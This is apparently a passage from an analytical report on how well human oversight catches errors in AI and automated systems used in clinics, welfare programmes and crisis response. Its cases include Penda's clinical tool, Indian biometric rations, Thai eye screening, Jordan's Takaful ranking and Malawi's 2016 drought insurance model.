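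In the 2,000 consultations that the physicians reviewed, they did tend to rate care higher when the tool was used, with about 70% greater odds of a higher rating for both the diagnosis and the treatment plan. Visits took a median of 11 minutes in both groups, so the large increase in time found in the first study did not recur.

Better-rated care may have failed to produce a measurable benefit for several reasons. Treatment rarely failed in either group, and the researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. Penda's standards were already fairly high. Some clinicians in the comparison group may also have used the tool in the earlier study and kept applying what they learned.

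The physicians also reviewed 1,000 of the model's red alerts. They rated about 92% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians, who this time had no extra incentives to use the tool, followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The physicians judged the clinician's decision unjustified in 71.6% of cases. Since clinicians had rejected only 232 alerts outright, the physicians must also have faulted many decisions to follow the advice in part. The 23.2% can't be compared with the 20% that Penda reached after coaching, because it is a share of alerts rather than visits.

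During the trial, 27 patients went to hospital and 6 died. An independent review linked none of these events to the tool, but Agweyu and colleagues warn that the trial was too small to provide much evidence about rare harms. By a rough calculation, a harm that does not occur among 4,693 patients could still have a true rate as high as about 1 in 1,560. That would be some 250 patients across the 400,000 visits Penda handles each year.

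The trial also had better oversight than an ordinary clinic would. Investigators had to report each death or hospitalisation to an independent safety board within 48 hours of learning about it, and the board could recommend a suspension. A clinic that simply bought the tool would have no such board, and it could not rely on Kenya's medical device regulator, which had decided the product fell outside its remit.

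### When the advice is wrong

Penda's clinicians often ignored good advice. Human oversight of AI is supposed to prevent the opposite mistake, accepting bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial in Pakistan that tested for this mistake directly. The trial gave 44 physicians 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult recommendations from GPT-4o alongside their usual sources. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

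The physicians who received the flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. The physicians given flawed advice also ranked the right diagnosis first less often, in 76.1% of cases against 90.5%. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the model.

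Training did not make these physicians immune to bad advice, but all of them had been trained, so the trial cannot show whether training helped. No group worked without AI, so the 14-point difference combines two effects. Bad advice misled one group, and good advice probably helped the other. An organisation deciding whether to adopt such a tool would need to know how both groups compare with physicians working alone. The cases were also fictitious, so the physicians could not examine a patient or ask further questions.

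Experience offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

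The simulated system was wrong more often than a hospital would probably tolerate, but a lower error rate might not make people more alert, because users have even more reason to stop checking a tool that has been right for months. An aid agency that replaces experienced staff with new recruits during an emergency should therefore expect to miss more wrong outputs, even if the software has not changed.

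### Fingerprints for food in Jharkhand

India's national identity system, Aadhaar, links a number to a person's fingerprints and other biometric data. In Jharkhand, a state in eastern India, the government made people scan a finger at the ration shop before they could collect subsidised food. It wanted to stop leakage, the gap between what a government hands out and what the intended recipients get. The danger was that the machines would also cause exclusion errors, in which eligible people are denied food.

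Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025) studied the reform in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, using a randomised experiment and a natural experiment comparing areas as policy changed. They found that corruption fell, but 1.5–2 million legitimate recipients lost access to benefits at some point during the reforms.

An earlier, 2020 version of the paper separates two steps. In the first, the state had shops in randomly chosen areas start requiring a fingerprint. This did not reduce leakage, but it made collecting food slightly harder for the average household. Households that had not yet linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card lost about 10% of their benefits.

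In the second step, the state used the machines' sales records to calculate how much grain each shop should still have, and reduced new deliveries accordingly. Leakage then fell sharply, but so did the amount of food households received. Dealers who had already sold the missing grain on the black market had less to hand out, so their customers bore part of the loss.

In the first step, the loss fell on people with weak links to the state's records. An earlier survey of 890 households in Jharkhand by the economist Jean Drèze and colleagues suggests who they were. *Integrating Biometric Authentication in India's Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2022) reports that 7% of the households surveyed, mainly elderly couples and widows living alone, had no member with an Aadhaar number.

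The two groups of economists disagree about how to describe the reform. *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, a reply by Drèze and co-authors, called the trial team's public summary misleading and the reform "pain without gain". The trial team defended its account. They disagree mainly about how much weight to give the second step, which reduced leakage but did not last long. For the fingerprint requirement alone, "pain without gain" fits the trial's own results, because leakage did not fall and some of the poorest households lost food.

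An office that looked only at its own records could have missed this harm. Indian officials claimed to have saved $2.1 billion in food subsidies by deleting 23 million duplicate entries, but Muralidharan and colleagues point out that no one can tell from such a figure how many genuine recipients were deleted. Opinion surveys can mislead too. In a large 2019 Indian survey, 67% of people who had been denied a service because of Aadhaar still said they were satisfied with Aadhaar. To measure exclusion, researchers had to visit households and compare what each had received with what the state said it had sent.

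### Smartcards in Andhra Pradesh

The same three economists had earlier tested a biometric system with much better results. The government of Andhra Pradesh, a state in south-eastern India, introduced Smartcards to pay pensions and the wages of people on a rural employment scheme. The economists decided by lottery which areas of eight districts, with a rural population of about 20 million, would get the cards first. They compared these areas with others that got the cards two years later, using official payment records and nearly 16,000 household surveys.

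Workers in the areas with Smartcards waited 29% less time for their pay and spent 19% less time collecting it. They reported earning 24% more per week from the scheme, although the government spent no more. Leakage fell by 41%, or 12.7 percentage points. The system helped the workers it checked, because their extra money came from funds that officials or others had been taking.

One obvious difference between the states was the fallback when a scan failed. In Andhra Pradesh, staff could take a fingerprint on paper, or a trusted local official could vouch for the person. Jharkhand was supposed to send a one-time password to the recipient's phone, but few recipients had a reliably available phone number correctly linked to their Aadhaar account.

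| | Andhra Pradesh | Jharkhand |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Wages and pensions | Subsidised food |
| Who hands it over | A bank and a separate local agent | The ration shop dealer |
| Fallback | Paper fingerprint or a local official | Password sent to a phone |
| Leakage | Fell by 41% for wages | Fell only after the state cut deliveries |
| Effect on recipients | Higher earnings and faster pay | 1.5–2 million lost access at some point |

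### Does the fallback explain the difference?

Muralidharan and colleagues say that simple offline fallback methods in Andhra Pradesh appear to have significantly reduced exclusion. Such methods may help a widow whose fingerprint the scanner cannot read, since she may well know a village official but may not own a phone.

The fallback cannot explain why leakage fell in one state and not in the other, since if anything it gives a dishonest official a way around the machine. A better explanation is how people stole and who handled the money. Before the Smartcards, the local employee who reported how much work people had done also handled their wages. The reform sent the wages through a bank and a separate agent instead. In Jharkhand the dealer still weighed out the grain. A fingerprint proves that a customer came to the shop, but the dealer can still give her four kilos and record five.

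A better fallback would not have prevented the losses in Jharkhand's second step either, because once a shop had too little grain, even people whose fingerprints worked could go home with less.

The survey by Drèze and colleagues allows a small comparison within Jharkhand, because some shops checked fingerprints offline. Households made 1.1 trips a month in villages with offline shops and 1.5 in villages where the machines needed a connection. But they bought about 93% of their entitlement in both groups of villages. In the offline villages, 70% of households wanted the machines removed, compared with 64% in the online villages. Working offline seems to have saved people some trips without getting them more food. However, the survey covered only seven offline shops, and they were not randomly assigned to work offline.

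Krishna, a district of Andhra Pradesh, offers a closer comparison. Researchers surveyed 556 recipients of food rations and other benefits there in 2018–2019. Rations required Aadhaar, as in Jharkhand, but village revenue officers could approve a transaction when the technology failed. About 2% of recipients said they had lost rations because of a technical failure, and the researchers reported that officials resolved these problems quickly. About 70% of ration recipients preferred the new system to the old one. This fits the view that fewer people are excluded when an official can step in after a failure. But Krishna is the richest district in the state, and its officials had not tried to purge the lists while they introduced the machines, so they may have made fewer mistakes to begin with.

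The fallback therefore probably explains part of the difference in who was turned away, and little or none of the difference in theft. Neither trial varied the fallback, so its exact effect is unknown. A state could measure it by installing the same machines in every shop and randomly choosing the shops where a local official may override them.

### Conditions that trials leave out

All of these trials took place in functioning institutions. Penda had cloud-based records, a quality team that could inspect more than 8,000 model responses a day, and managers with time to coach. The second Penda trial left out patients who needed immediate emergency treatment. In Andhra Pradesh, the state government let researchers decide the order in which a large reform was rolled out, and kept to that order for two years. An agency in a war zone might have none of these advantages, and could see worse results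 from the same tool.

Randomized trials also cannot test some of the worst threats to oversight. No ethics committee would let researchers randomly assign officials to be threatened by a militia, or close half of a region's clinics to see who notices errors in the other half. If a government seized a list of recipients or a ministry collapsed during a trial, the event might affect both groups, leaving no unaffected group for comparison.

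Penda's tool sends each record to a model over the internet, so its warnings stop when the connection fails. Lost connections also caused problems for an AI eye-screening system in Thai clinics, and researchers could use trials to learn more about their effects. Agweyu and colleagues note that long reliance on automated reasoning could erode clinicians' skills. A clinic network could check for this by switching the tool off for a day at randomly chosen clinics and comparing the clinicians' decisions that day with their decisions before they had the tool.

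## Field observation of AI tools in clinics, aid programmes and crisis analysis

Trials like those at Penda measure what researchers chose in advance. Field observers watch people use a system and ask them questions, so they can find problems that nobody had thought to look for. They often learn that staff or applicants have a way around the system, or know something about it that its managers do not. Observers are much less able to estimate how often the system goes wrong, because they meet only some of the people affected, and those people cannot report errors they did not notice.

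### Eye screening in Thai clinics

In late 2018, Google began testing an AI system in Thailand that looks for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can cause blindness if not caught early. Thailand had about 4.5 million patients and only 200 retinal specialists, according to *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 article in MIT Technology Review. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, who could take up to 10 weeks to reply. The AI could in principle give a result in under 10 minutes, with more than 90% accuracy.

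Google researchers regularly visited 11 clinics over eight months to see how nurses used a deep learning system that graded pictures of patients' eyes. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) reports that clinics with few resources found it hard to meet the system's standard for picture quality. The system was designed to reject pictures below that standard to protect its accuracy. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients whose pictures were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even if the nurse thought the picture showed a healthy eye.

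Nurses retook or edited pictures that the system rejected, which sometimes wasted their time. Editing could also be risky, because the system rejects dark or blurred pictures on the grounds that they may hide signs of disease. If a nurse edits one until the system accepts it, the system may give a confident answer about an eye that the camera never captured properly.

The system also had to upload each picture to the cloud, and several clinics had poor internet connections. Nurses can do little about a slow connection except ask people to wait. One nurse described patients who had been waiting since 6 a.m. while staff screened only 10 in the first two hours.

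The interviews also showed how little authority the nurses had. Before the clinics had the AI, nurses looked at the pictures first, but several told Beede and colleagues that doctors dismissed their readings. "They don't believe us," one said. Some hoped the AI's results would prove them right. But letting nurses overrule the system might not have been safe, because most did not know how to judge how severe the disease was.

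During the study, Google changed the procedure so that a rejected picture no longer led automatically to a referral. Eye specialists began to review rejected pictures alongside the patient's medical records (Beede 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). This spared some patients a needless journey, but it took up the time of the specialists whose scarcity was the reason for using AI.

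Specialists were also the safeguard against wrong grades. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites where regional retina specialists checked every picture. The system detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, and the specialists detected 84.8%. The specialists' check is still useful if they catch some of the cases the system misses, but only if patients are referred when either the system or the specialist flags them. If the specialist's reading replaced the system's, more patients would go untreated.

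### What later eye-screening programmes changed

*Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports on Google's system in Tamil Nadu, where it had screened more than 600,000 patients. Staff take up to three photographs of each eye, and if none is usable, they widen the patient's pupils with drops and try again. About once every three months, the researchers have ophthalmologists grade a random sample of the photographs to get an error rate, which interviews could not provide.

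In 4,537 sampled pictures, the system flagged all 146 patients with the most severe forms of the disease for referral. But it rejected 20.9% of pictures, about the same share as in Thailand. The ophthalmologists found only 13.1% unreadable, so the system rejected at least 351 pictures that a person could have graded. It rejected 32.5% of pictures from patients over 60, compared with 14.9% from younger ones.

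A system that accepts poor pictures may instead miss disease. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* describes a test of a different product at an Indian community health centre. Human graders could not read the pictures of 50 eyes, 21 of which had cataracts, but the software accepted 46 of the 50. It detected only 78.9% of the cases serious enough to refer. Accepting poor pictures may not be the only reason it missed cases, but a clinic that bought this product to avoid rejected pictures would also have missed about a fifth of the patients who needed referral.

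Google now licenses its model to partners in India and Thailand, who aim to do 6 million screenings over ten years. If the system kept rejecting a fifth of pictures, about 1.2 million of those screenings would need another photograph or a specialist.

### Errors in a crisis-analysis tool

Analysts in a humanitarian crisis often have more reports than they have time to read. GANNET SituationHub, a tool from the organisation Data Friendly Space, summarises these reports using a language model that draws on a limited collection of documents. In *Beyond the algorithm*, Mahanta and Johnson give the organisation's own account of several errors.

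| Error | Who caught it | Stage | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated government propaganda as crisis news after the March 2025 earthquake in Myanmar | The Myanmar Information Management Unit, an outside body | After the material had entered the tool's analysis | Staff removed it by hand |
| Cited a UNICEF appeal but took the information from a similar report on Cameroon | Not stated | Not stated | Analysts pass such errors to the technical team, which adjusts the system |
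| Merged Gaza and the West Bank into one picture | Apparently the organisation's analysts | Repeatedly, in draft output | Edits before publication, then a change to the system so that it reports by governorate |

The propaganda was the hardest of these to spot because it imitated the language and layout of genuine crisis reports. Mahanta and Johnson write that every source enters the tool through human curation, but also that the tool took in the propaganda automatically. Perhaps staff choose the outlets and the software then collects everything those outlets publish. In that case, staff could approve a source without reading the item that causes the trouble.

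Only reviewers who knew Myanmar's media and did not work for the developer flagged the material. Removing it by hand protected that analysis, but the next official statement in the same style could get in the same way. Mahanta and Johnson argue that filters must deal with disinformation that imitates legitimate sources, but do not describe a filter that does.

The tool summarised Gaza and the West Bank together, although their needs were very different, and this hid how severe conditions in Gaza were. An analyst could separate the two areas in one report, but the tool would merge them again in the next, so the technical team changed the geographical level at which the tool worked.

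After talking to aid workers in the Palestinian territories, Data Friendly Space also adopted a policy of not naming certain organisations in the tool's output there, to protect staff, keep access and maintain relations with the authorities. Mahanta and Johnson admit that this makes the output somewhat less accurate. A human reviewer can also make a summary less complete for reasons that a reader at headquarters cannot see.

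They recommend light review for background information and closer review for anything that affects who gets resources. That saves time, but someone has to decide how important a text is before anyone has checked it. For example, a background paragraph that treated Gaza and the West Bank as one place might look harmless and get only light review.

Other agencies can learn from a developer that publishes its own failures, but the developer chooses which failures to publish. Mahanta and Johnson do not report how many summaries the analysts checked or how many errors they found. Their examples show that analysts can catch these kinds of error, but not how many they missed.

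### From reviewed answers to direct ones

The International Rescue Committee (IRC), a large aid organisation, has published a score for its AI tool. The IRC's Signpost service gives local information to people in crises and lets them ask moderators for individual help. Before using an AI assistant with the public, the IRC tested it for six months in Greece, Italy, El Salvador and Kenya.

Moderators and protection officers judged whether the assistant's answers were safe, centred on the client and sensitive to trauma. Annan (2026) reports in *I’m a humanitarian leader who’s all in on AI. Here’s why* that the share of answers that passed rose from 52% to 77%. Staff said they worked about 70% faster. Because nearly one answer in four still failed, the IRC had a person review every response and kept the most sensitive questions away from the model.

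The 77% figure describes the model's drafts, not how many bad drafts the moderators caught. During the test, staff were looking for faults and had standards to score against, while a moderator with a queue of worried people has less time for each answer. Moderators may be faster because they don't have to write each reply, or partly because they read the drafts less carefully. The IRC could measure this by putting drafts with known errors into the queue and counting how many the moderators let through.

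The IRC has since built a platform for AI agents that can detect when they have reached their limits and can reply directly once they have proved reliable. It has piloted these agents in eight countries, where they support staff and, in some places, deal with users directly. The IRC says it gives each agent a defined role, limits what it may draw on, monitors every deployment, and evaluates every use for safety and cost.

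Where agents reply directly, staff no longer check answers before users see them, and a user may have missed a deadline or gone to the wrong office before a moderator reads the conversation. The IRC's account does not specify how many conversations staff read, how soon they read them, or what score an agent needs before it can reply without a reviewer. The IRC says that evaluations of response quality and unintended effects are under way and that it is publishing what it learns. The 77% from the earlier test cannot replace those results, because the agents are new systems and may perform better or worse.

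Funding will affect how much human review continues. Annan points out that aid has shrunk by 25% since 2024 and sees this as a reason to use AI, but the same cuts make it harder to pay moderators.

### Jordan's poverty ranking

Jordan's Takaful programme, which the World Bank helps fund, pays poor families 40 to 136 dinars (about $56 to $192) a month. In the first half of 2022, more than 400,000 households applied for 120,000 places. The government's National Aid Fund first removes households that do not meet basic conditions. It then ranks the rest from poorest to least poor, using a formula with 57 indicators such as family size, housing and electricity use. Most of the data come from a registry connected to 37 government agencies. It is unclear whether the formula uses AI.

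Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023) draws on 70 interviews, including 36 with people who had applied to Takaful, and on posts in two Facebook groups. It describes an online form that returned an error message when a family's expenses exceeded its income. Many poor families do spend more than they earn, covering the difference with loans or help from relatives. Ten applicants said they had overstated their income or understated their spending to get the form accepted. One man who had lost his job entered an income of 300 dinars.

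This workaround could hurt the people who used it. If an applicant declares more income than the formula estimates, the Fund ranks the household by the declared figure. Someone who inflated their income to get past the error message may therefore have made their family look less poor, on a form that would seem complete and plausible to officials.

The Fund denied that the form required expenses to match income, and said they could be about 20% higher. It had introduced the limit after an audit found many people declaring high expenses and no income. But one of the Fund's employees in the south said that expenses had to match income, as did workers at the shops that help applicants fill in the form. One shop employee had managed to submit forms with expenses 18 to 20 dinars above income, but only for applicants with a medical condition. Managers in Amman may have described the rule correctly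 while shop employees knew better what the form accepted.

People also adapted to the rules on cars. A car less than five years old disqualifies a household, and an older one can lower its chances. In the village of Burbaita, where families use old cars to fetch water, a community activist had six or seven of his neighbours' cars registered in his name, so the registry listed the wrong owner for each.

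Some exclusions came from the rules themselves. The formula counts only Jordanian members of a household, and Jordanian women generally cannot pass their citizenship to their children. The Fund therefore counts most families of a Jordanian woman and a foreign husband as one person, however many children they have. A reviewer checking whether the formula worked as designed would not identify these exclusions as errors.

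### The replies from the Fund and the World Bank

The Fund replied that a new car or a business worth at least 3,000 dinars automatically excludes a household, but that no other indicator does so on its own. About a quarter of the families receiving money owned a car. The Fund declined to release the full list of indicators and weights, which it said were for internal use and "constantly changing". Rejected applicants therefore had to guess why they were rejected, and several people who blamed their car may have been wrong.

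The World Bank called Takaful one of Jordan's most redistributive and cost-effective programmes against poverty. According to the Jordanian government, a simulation by the Bank using household survey data showed that the formula estimated poverty well. That is evidence about the formula but not about the accuracy of application forms, because applicants may have to change their answers to get past an error message and survey respondents do not. A fuller test would be to visit a random sample of applicants, including rejected ones, and compare their circumstances with their forms.

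The Fund visited homes to check applications, and it corrected the registry and re-ranked families when it found mistakes. These visits could catch errors that no database would show, but they also introduced the visitor's own idea of poverty into the assessment. During a video visit, an interviewer asked one couple to point the camera at something messy that showed they were really in need.

Human Rights Watch did not choose its interviewees at random, and people with a grievance are more likely to post in a Facebook group, so its findings cannot show how often Takaful wrongly excludes people. The organisation also opposes ranking people by poverty and wants universal benefits. Part of the hardship it describes comes from the budget. With 400,000 applicants for 120,000 places, even a perfect ranking would have turned away many poor families. Its detailed accounts of the form, the cars and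 the foreign husbands do not depend on the sample being representative.

### A hundred thousand appeals

Rejected families could appeal online, by phone or at one of the Fund's offices. The Fund received about 100,000 appeals between January and October 2022, which it attributed to tighter eligibility rules. It had 107 employees for the whole programme. Even if all of them had worked on appeals, each would have had to handle about 934.

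The call centre had 13 operators for almost 30,000 calls a month. With 22 working days, that is about 105 calls a day for each operator, or less than five minutes per call in an eight-hour day without a break. That is enough time to look up the status of a case, but hardly enough to investigate whether a car in the registry belongs to somebody else.

The Fund said that it had responded to 98% of grievances, but a response can merely repeat the decision. One woman, whose foreign husband had died, appealed online after three rejections, and the Fund confirmed its decision without explaining it. To judge whether appeals work as a safeguard, an overseer would need to know how many decisions staff reversed and why.

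Many people never appealed. In a 2020 survey by the Fund and UNICEF, 67% of the applicants surveyed did not know that Takaful had a helpline. One man whose payments had stopped travelled to an office about 90 minutes from his home, found dozens of people ahead of him, and gave up. The number of appeals is therefore a poor measure of the number of errors. It may include many appeals against correct decisions and omit the people with the strongest cases.

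### Getting through on a slow connection

Connectivity often fails in ways that no one would report as an outage. When Human Rights Watch investigated, 35% of Jordan's population had no mobile broadband and 21% had no mobile phone. Misha'al, a father in Dhiban, could not load the application page properly on his phone. He paid 2 dinars for a bus to a shop about 35 kilometres away, 3 dinars for help with the form, and later 3.5 dinars in fees to withdraw the money.

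An application from the shop would look to the Fund like any other online application, so managers who counted these forms could conclude that people were coping well with the website. The Fund told Human Rights Watch that it planned to wind down its 290 temporary registration centres and its mobile registration buses because people were getting used to applying online. In an earlier survey, 74% of respondents in the south had applied at one of the Fund's centres, compared with 28% in the central region around Amman.

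Utkar reports that AI tools which work in a controlled pilot may work less well where connections are weak, hardware is limited or staff keep leaving. Some designers plan for these conditions from the start. The IRC's aprendIA, a chatbot that helps teachers in north-east Nigeria, was reaching 4,700 of them by early 2026. It runs on messaging apps they already have, needs little bandwidth and lets them reply when they can. Overseers still need a way to see what the chatbot told each teacher.

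### Takaful since the investigation

The programme has grown considerably and supported 198,868 households in 2025, according to Zawya's *Jordan*, a news report on the Fund's annual figures. The Fund also surveyed 36,866 households in the field and said it had fully addressed all complaints. Neither that claim nor the earlier response rate shows how many families got their money back.

Jordan's government also plans to extend the registry to five more services, including health insurance, energy support and help for people with disabilities, according to the World Bank's *Jordan's National Aid Fund Cash Transfer Program* (2024). The National Aid Fund's *Stakeholder Engagement Plan* (2025) would make the registry the only way for citizens to apply for five government social services.

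A shared registry could spare people from proving the same facts to several offices. One woman interviewed in 2022 or 2023 had given up renewing her health insurance because she needed papers from so many offices. But a shared registry also creates a risk of common-cause failure, in which one error affects several programmes at once. If the registry wrongly lists a family as owning a new car, the mistake could affect the family's cash payments, health insurance and help with energy bills, and each office would find that the others' records matched its own.

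The government has also begun to change the complaints system. Ammon News' *World Bank disburses $111mln to Jordan's Social Protection Program* reports that work has started on temporary arrangements to keep complaints moving during the transition, and that the Ministry of Social Development expected to launch a new social registry by June 2026, after missing a target of late 2025. Complaints staff will be under most pressure just after such a launch, when old errors move into the new registry and families start finding out what it has recorded about them.

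## Malawi, 2016: a drought model that missed a national emergency

Errors in Jordan's poverty ranking affected individual families, but in Malawi an outdated assumption in a drought model delayed money for a whole country. The model belonged to African Risk Capacity, an African Union agency whose insurance company sells drought cover to governments. Malawi bought a policy for the 2015/16 farming season. The harvest failed, but the model estimated that almost nobody was affected.

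Each of the main post-mortems came from a source connected to the dispute. The insurer's own account defends its product. *The wrong model for resilience* (Reeves, 2017) criticises the product and was written for ActionAid, a charity that wants grants and social protection for poor countries instead of climate insurance. e-Pact's *Independent Evaluation of the African Risk Capacity (ARC)* (2017) is the most detached account, although the British aid ministry paid for it and had also helped to finance the insurer. The three accounts agree on most of the events but not on the cause.

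### From rainfall to a payout

The insurer's software, Africa RiskView, turned rain into a number of people in six steps:

1. Satellites estimate the rainfall in each ten-day period.
2. The model picks a planting date. In 2015/16 it assumed that maize started growing after any ten-day period with 20 mm of rain, even if a dry spell followed immediately.
3. It compares the rain with the water that maize needs at each stage of growth, carrying up to 50 mm of surplus over to the next period. The result is an index of how well the rain met the crop's needs.
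4. It compares each district's index with the median of the previous five seasons. If the index is no lower than the median, nobody in that district counts as affected.
5. In the other districts, it uses fixed data on the population's vulnerability to estimate how many people the shortfall affects.
6. It converts that number into the cost of helping them.

Malawi paid a premium of $4.7 million. The policy would pay out if the model's estimates exceeded 1.39 million affected people and a response cost of $58.58 million, or about $42 per person. Reeves calculated that the payout would be about 27% of the cost above the threshold, up to a maximum of $30 million. For example, helping 2.1 million affected people would cost about $88.5 million, which is $29.9 million above the threshold, so the payout would be about $8.1 million.

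Even the maximum payout would have covered only a small part of the $395 million the government later estimated it needed. The policy's main advantage was speed. Under Malawi's plan, the money would arrive in May 2016 so that food distribution could start by August.

### Two counts of the same drought

Halfway through the season, the model estimated that the drought would affect 4 million people. After several weeks of heavy rain, the estimate fell, and the final figure was 20,594 people, all in two central districts. That was 1.5% of the number needed for a payout.

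In April, Malawi's president declared a national disaster. In May, the government's vulnerability assessment committee, working with UN agencies and charities, found that 6.5 million people would be unable to meet their food needs and that the south was the worst-affected area.

The two counts measured different things. The committee counted everyone who was short of food, whatever the reason, and the country was still recovering from the previous year's floods and drought. The model was designed to isolate the effect of one season's poor rain, and it did not account for the rise in food prices after a bad harvest. These differences would produce some gap, but the committee's figure was more than 300 times the model's.

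### Why the type of maize mattered

The model assumed farmers grew maize that matures in 120 to 140 days, but many had switched to varieties that mature in about 90. A dry spell takes up a larger share of a shorter growing period, and the crop has less time to benefit from later rain.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, rain meets the maize's needs in every ten-day period except three. A 130-day crop has enough water in 10 of its 13 periods, or 77%. A 90-day crop planted on the same day has enough in 6 of 9, or 67%. If the cut-off for a normal season in that district were 70%, the model would count nobody as affected with the 130-day crop but could count thousands with the 90-day crop.

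In 2016, a three-week dry spell hit Malawi while the faster-maturing maize was flowering. The insurer's model assumed a slower-maturing variety that many farmers had not planted, and it calculated that later rain had saved the crop. When the insurer changed only the type of maize in the model, the estimated number of people affected rose from about 20,000 to 2 million, according to The Nation's *Malawi to receive K6bn drought insurance payout*.

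### Nine months to correct an error

Malawi's technical working group, made up of officials and experts who had helped adapt the model, refused to sign the end-of-season report in April because it did not match the ruined crops they could see. *2022 Payout Process Evaluation in Malawi* (Charlot and Mwamlima, 2024) dates the start of the insurer's investigation earlier, to February. But the group's refusal could not release any money, because the policy based payouts only on the index.

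Several ground surveys followed, each with a different weakness:

| Ground survey in 2016 | Coverage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Visits by the insurer and officials, April–May | Three districts | Could confirm a mismatch but not measure it nationally |
| Government committee's assessment, May | National | Counted hunger from all causes |
| First university study, May | Five districts | Looked where the mismatch was already obvious |
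| University household survey, August–September | National | Came after the date when food distribution should have begun |

The insurer commissioned both university studies from the Centre for Agricultural Research and Development in Lilongwe and described the household survey as independent. The centre presented its findings at a workshop, but the full study stayed unpublished, so outsiders could not check how well it supported the insurer's explanation.

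The insurer finished revising the model in September. Its members, including African governments with policies and the British and German backers, then voted unanimously to amend Malawi's policy. The Nation reported that they adopted the resolution in Washington on 8 October, while Charlot and Mwamlima list the approval under 15 November. African Risk Capacity (2016) announced the payout on 14 November, and the $8,106,846 arrived on 18 January 2017.

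Cash transfers to families began in March 2017, and the government postponed buying maize for its grain reserve until December. The committee's assessment had covered needs only up to March, so much of the spending came too late for the emergency it was meant to relieve.

Malawi could still appeal to donors through the ordinary system, which did not depend on the model but was also slow. In July, $304 million of the $395 million response plan was still unfunded. In November, the World Bank (2016) approved $174 million for food shortages and longer-term recovery, more than twenty times the insurance payout.

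### Who could have caught the wrong input?

The government had good reason to know that farmers were planting fast-maturing maize. Expecting a dry El Niño year, it had advised them to plant it and had given free seed of that kind to about 1.8 million people. Yet officials had agreed with the insurer on a model that assumed a slower-maturing crop. The university survey found that farmers had been moving to faster varieties over four seasons. A small survey before the policy began, or a check of the government's own seed programme, could have exposed the error.

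e-Pact found that agronomists and crop-weather specialists had too little say in adapting the model. Staff turnover had weakened the Malawian team, and several people told the evaluators that it had "graduated too early" from the insurer's training. The insurer's own specialists did much of the modelling behind the scenes. They had concentrated on making the model reproduce past droughts, according to Reeves, and a good match with the past can hide the fact that farmers have since changed what they grow.

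The overseers needed someone with the time and authority to check the model's assumptions about farming. Rain gauges, which Malawian experts had wanted to use instead of satellite estimates, would not have prevented this failure, because the insurer found that the satellite figures agreed with rainfall measured on the ground.

### Why the contract left no room for judgement

This kind of insurance, called parametric insurance, pays according to an index, so nobody has to assess the actual losses. That should make payment faster and prevent disputes. It also stops the policyholder from influencing the result. If officials could overrule the model, a government that had paid millions in premiums would have a reason to claim a drought every year. The insurer had also passed more than half of its drought risk to commercial reinsurers, which need to know in advance under what conditions they will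 have to pay.

The drawback of this certainty is "basis risk", the chance that the index will not match actual conditions. The insurer told Reeves that it had not expected basis risk to be a problem at national level. Its policy had no agreed procedure for reviewing a decision, and the insurer had no reserve fund for droughts that the model missed. It compared the model's results with conditions on the ground only after deciding whether to pay.

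People therefore exercised judgement by changing the contract after the season had ended. In its reply to ActionAid, African Risk Capacity denied negotiating the payout or making it as a favour, and said that correcting the data had triggered it. Reeves cites a September newspaper report in which Malawi's finance minister said the two sides had agreed on $4 million, which suggests bargaining. The public record does not establish whether the payout was negotiated.

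Either way, Malawi had no dependable right to a review. It received a payout after pressure from the press and civil society, and with the consent of the insurer's members. As late as November, the German government said it did not want to set a precedent for negotiating payouts when a policy's conditions had not been met. Another country with the same problem and less publicity might have received nothing.

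### Did the model work once its data were right?

The insurer argues that the software worked as designed and that the error came from the information about maize. The hundredfold jump in the count and the insurer's record in Senegal, Niger and Mauritania both support this. Droughts in those three countries had triggered payouts the year before, and the insurer says the model's estimates there were close to the actual outcomes.

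e-Pact accepted that the type of maize was probably a significant factor but could not confirm that it fully explained the failure. The original model had used an average of three common varieties, so the change of crop was less drastic than the insurer's account suggests. The university survey found low yields for both fast and slow maize. In it, 53% of farmers said that heat had made the dry spells worse, and the model did not take the season's actual temperatures into account.

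The corrected figure of 2 million was still less than a third of the committee's 6.5 million. The insurer said the corrected figure matched the drought's real effect on food security. To test that claim, outsiders would need a separate count of the people left hungry by that season's drought alone. In May 2017, Reeves could still find no detailed public analysis of the model's results.

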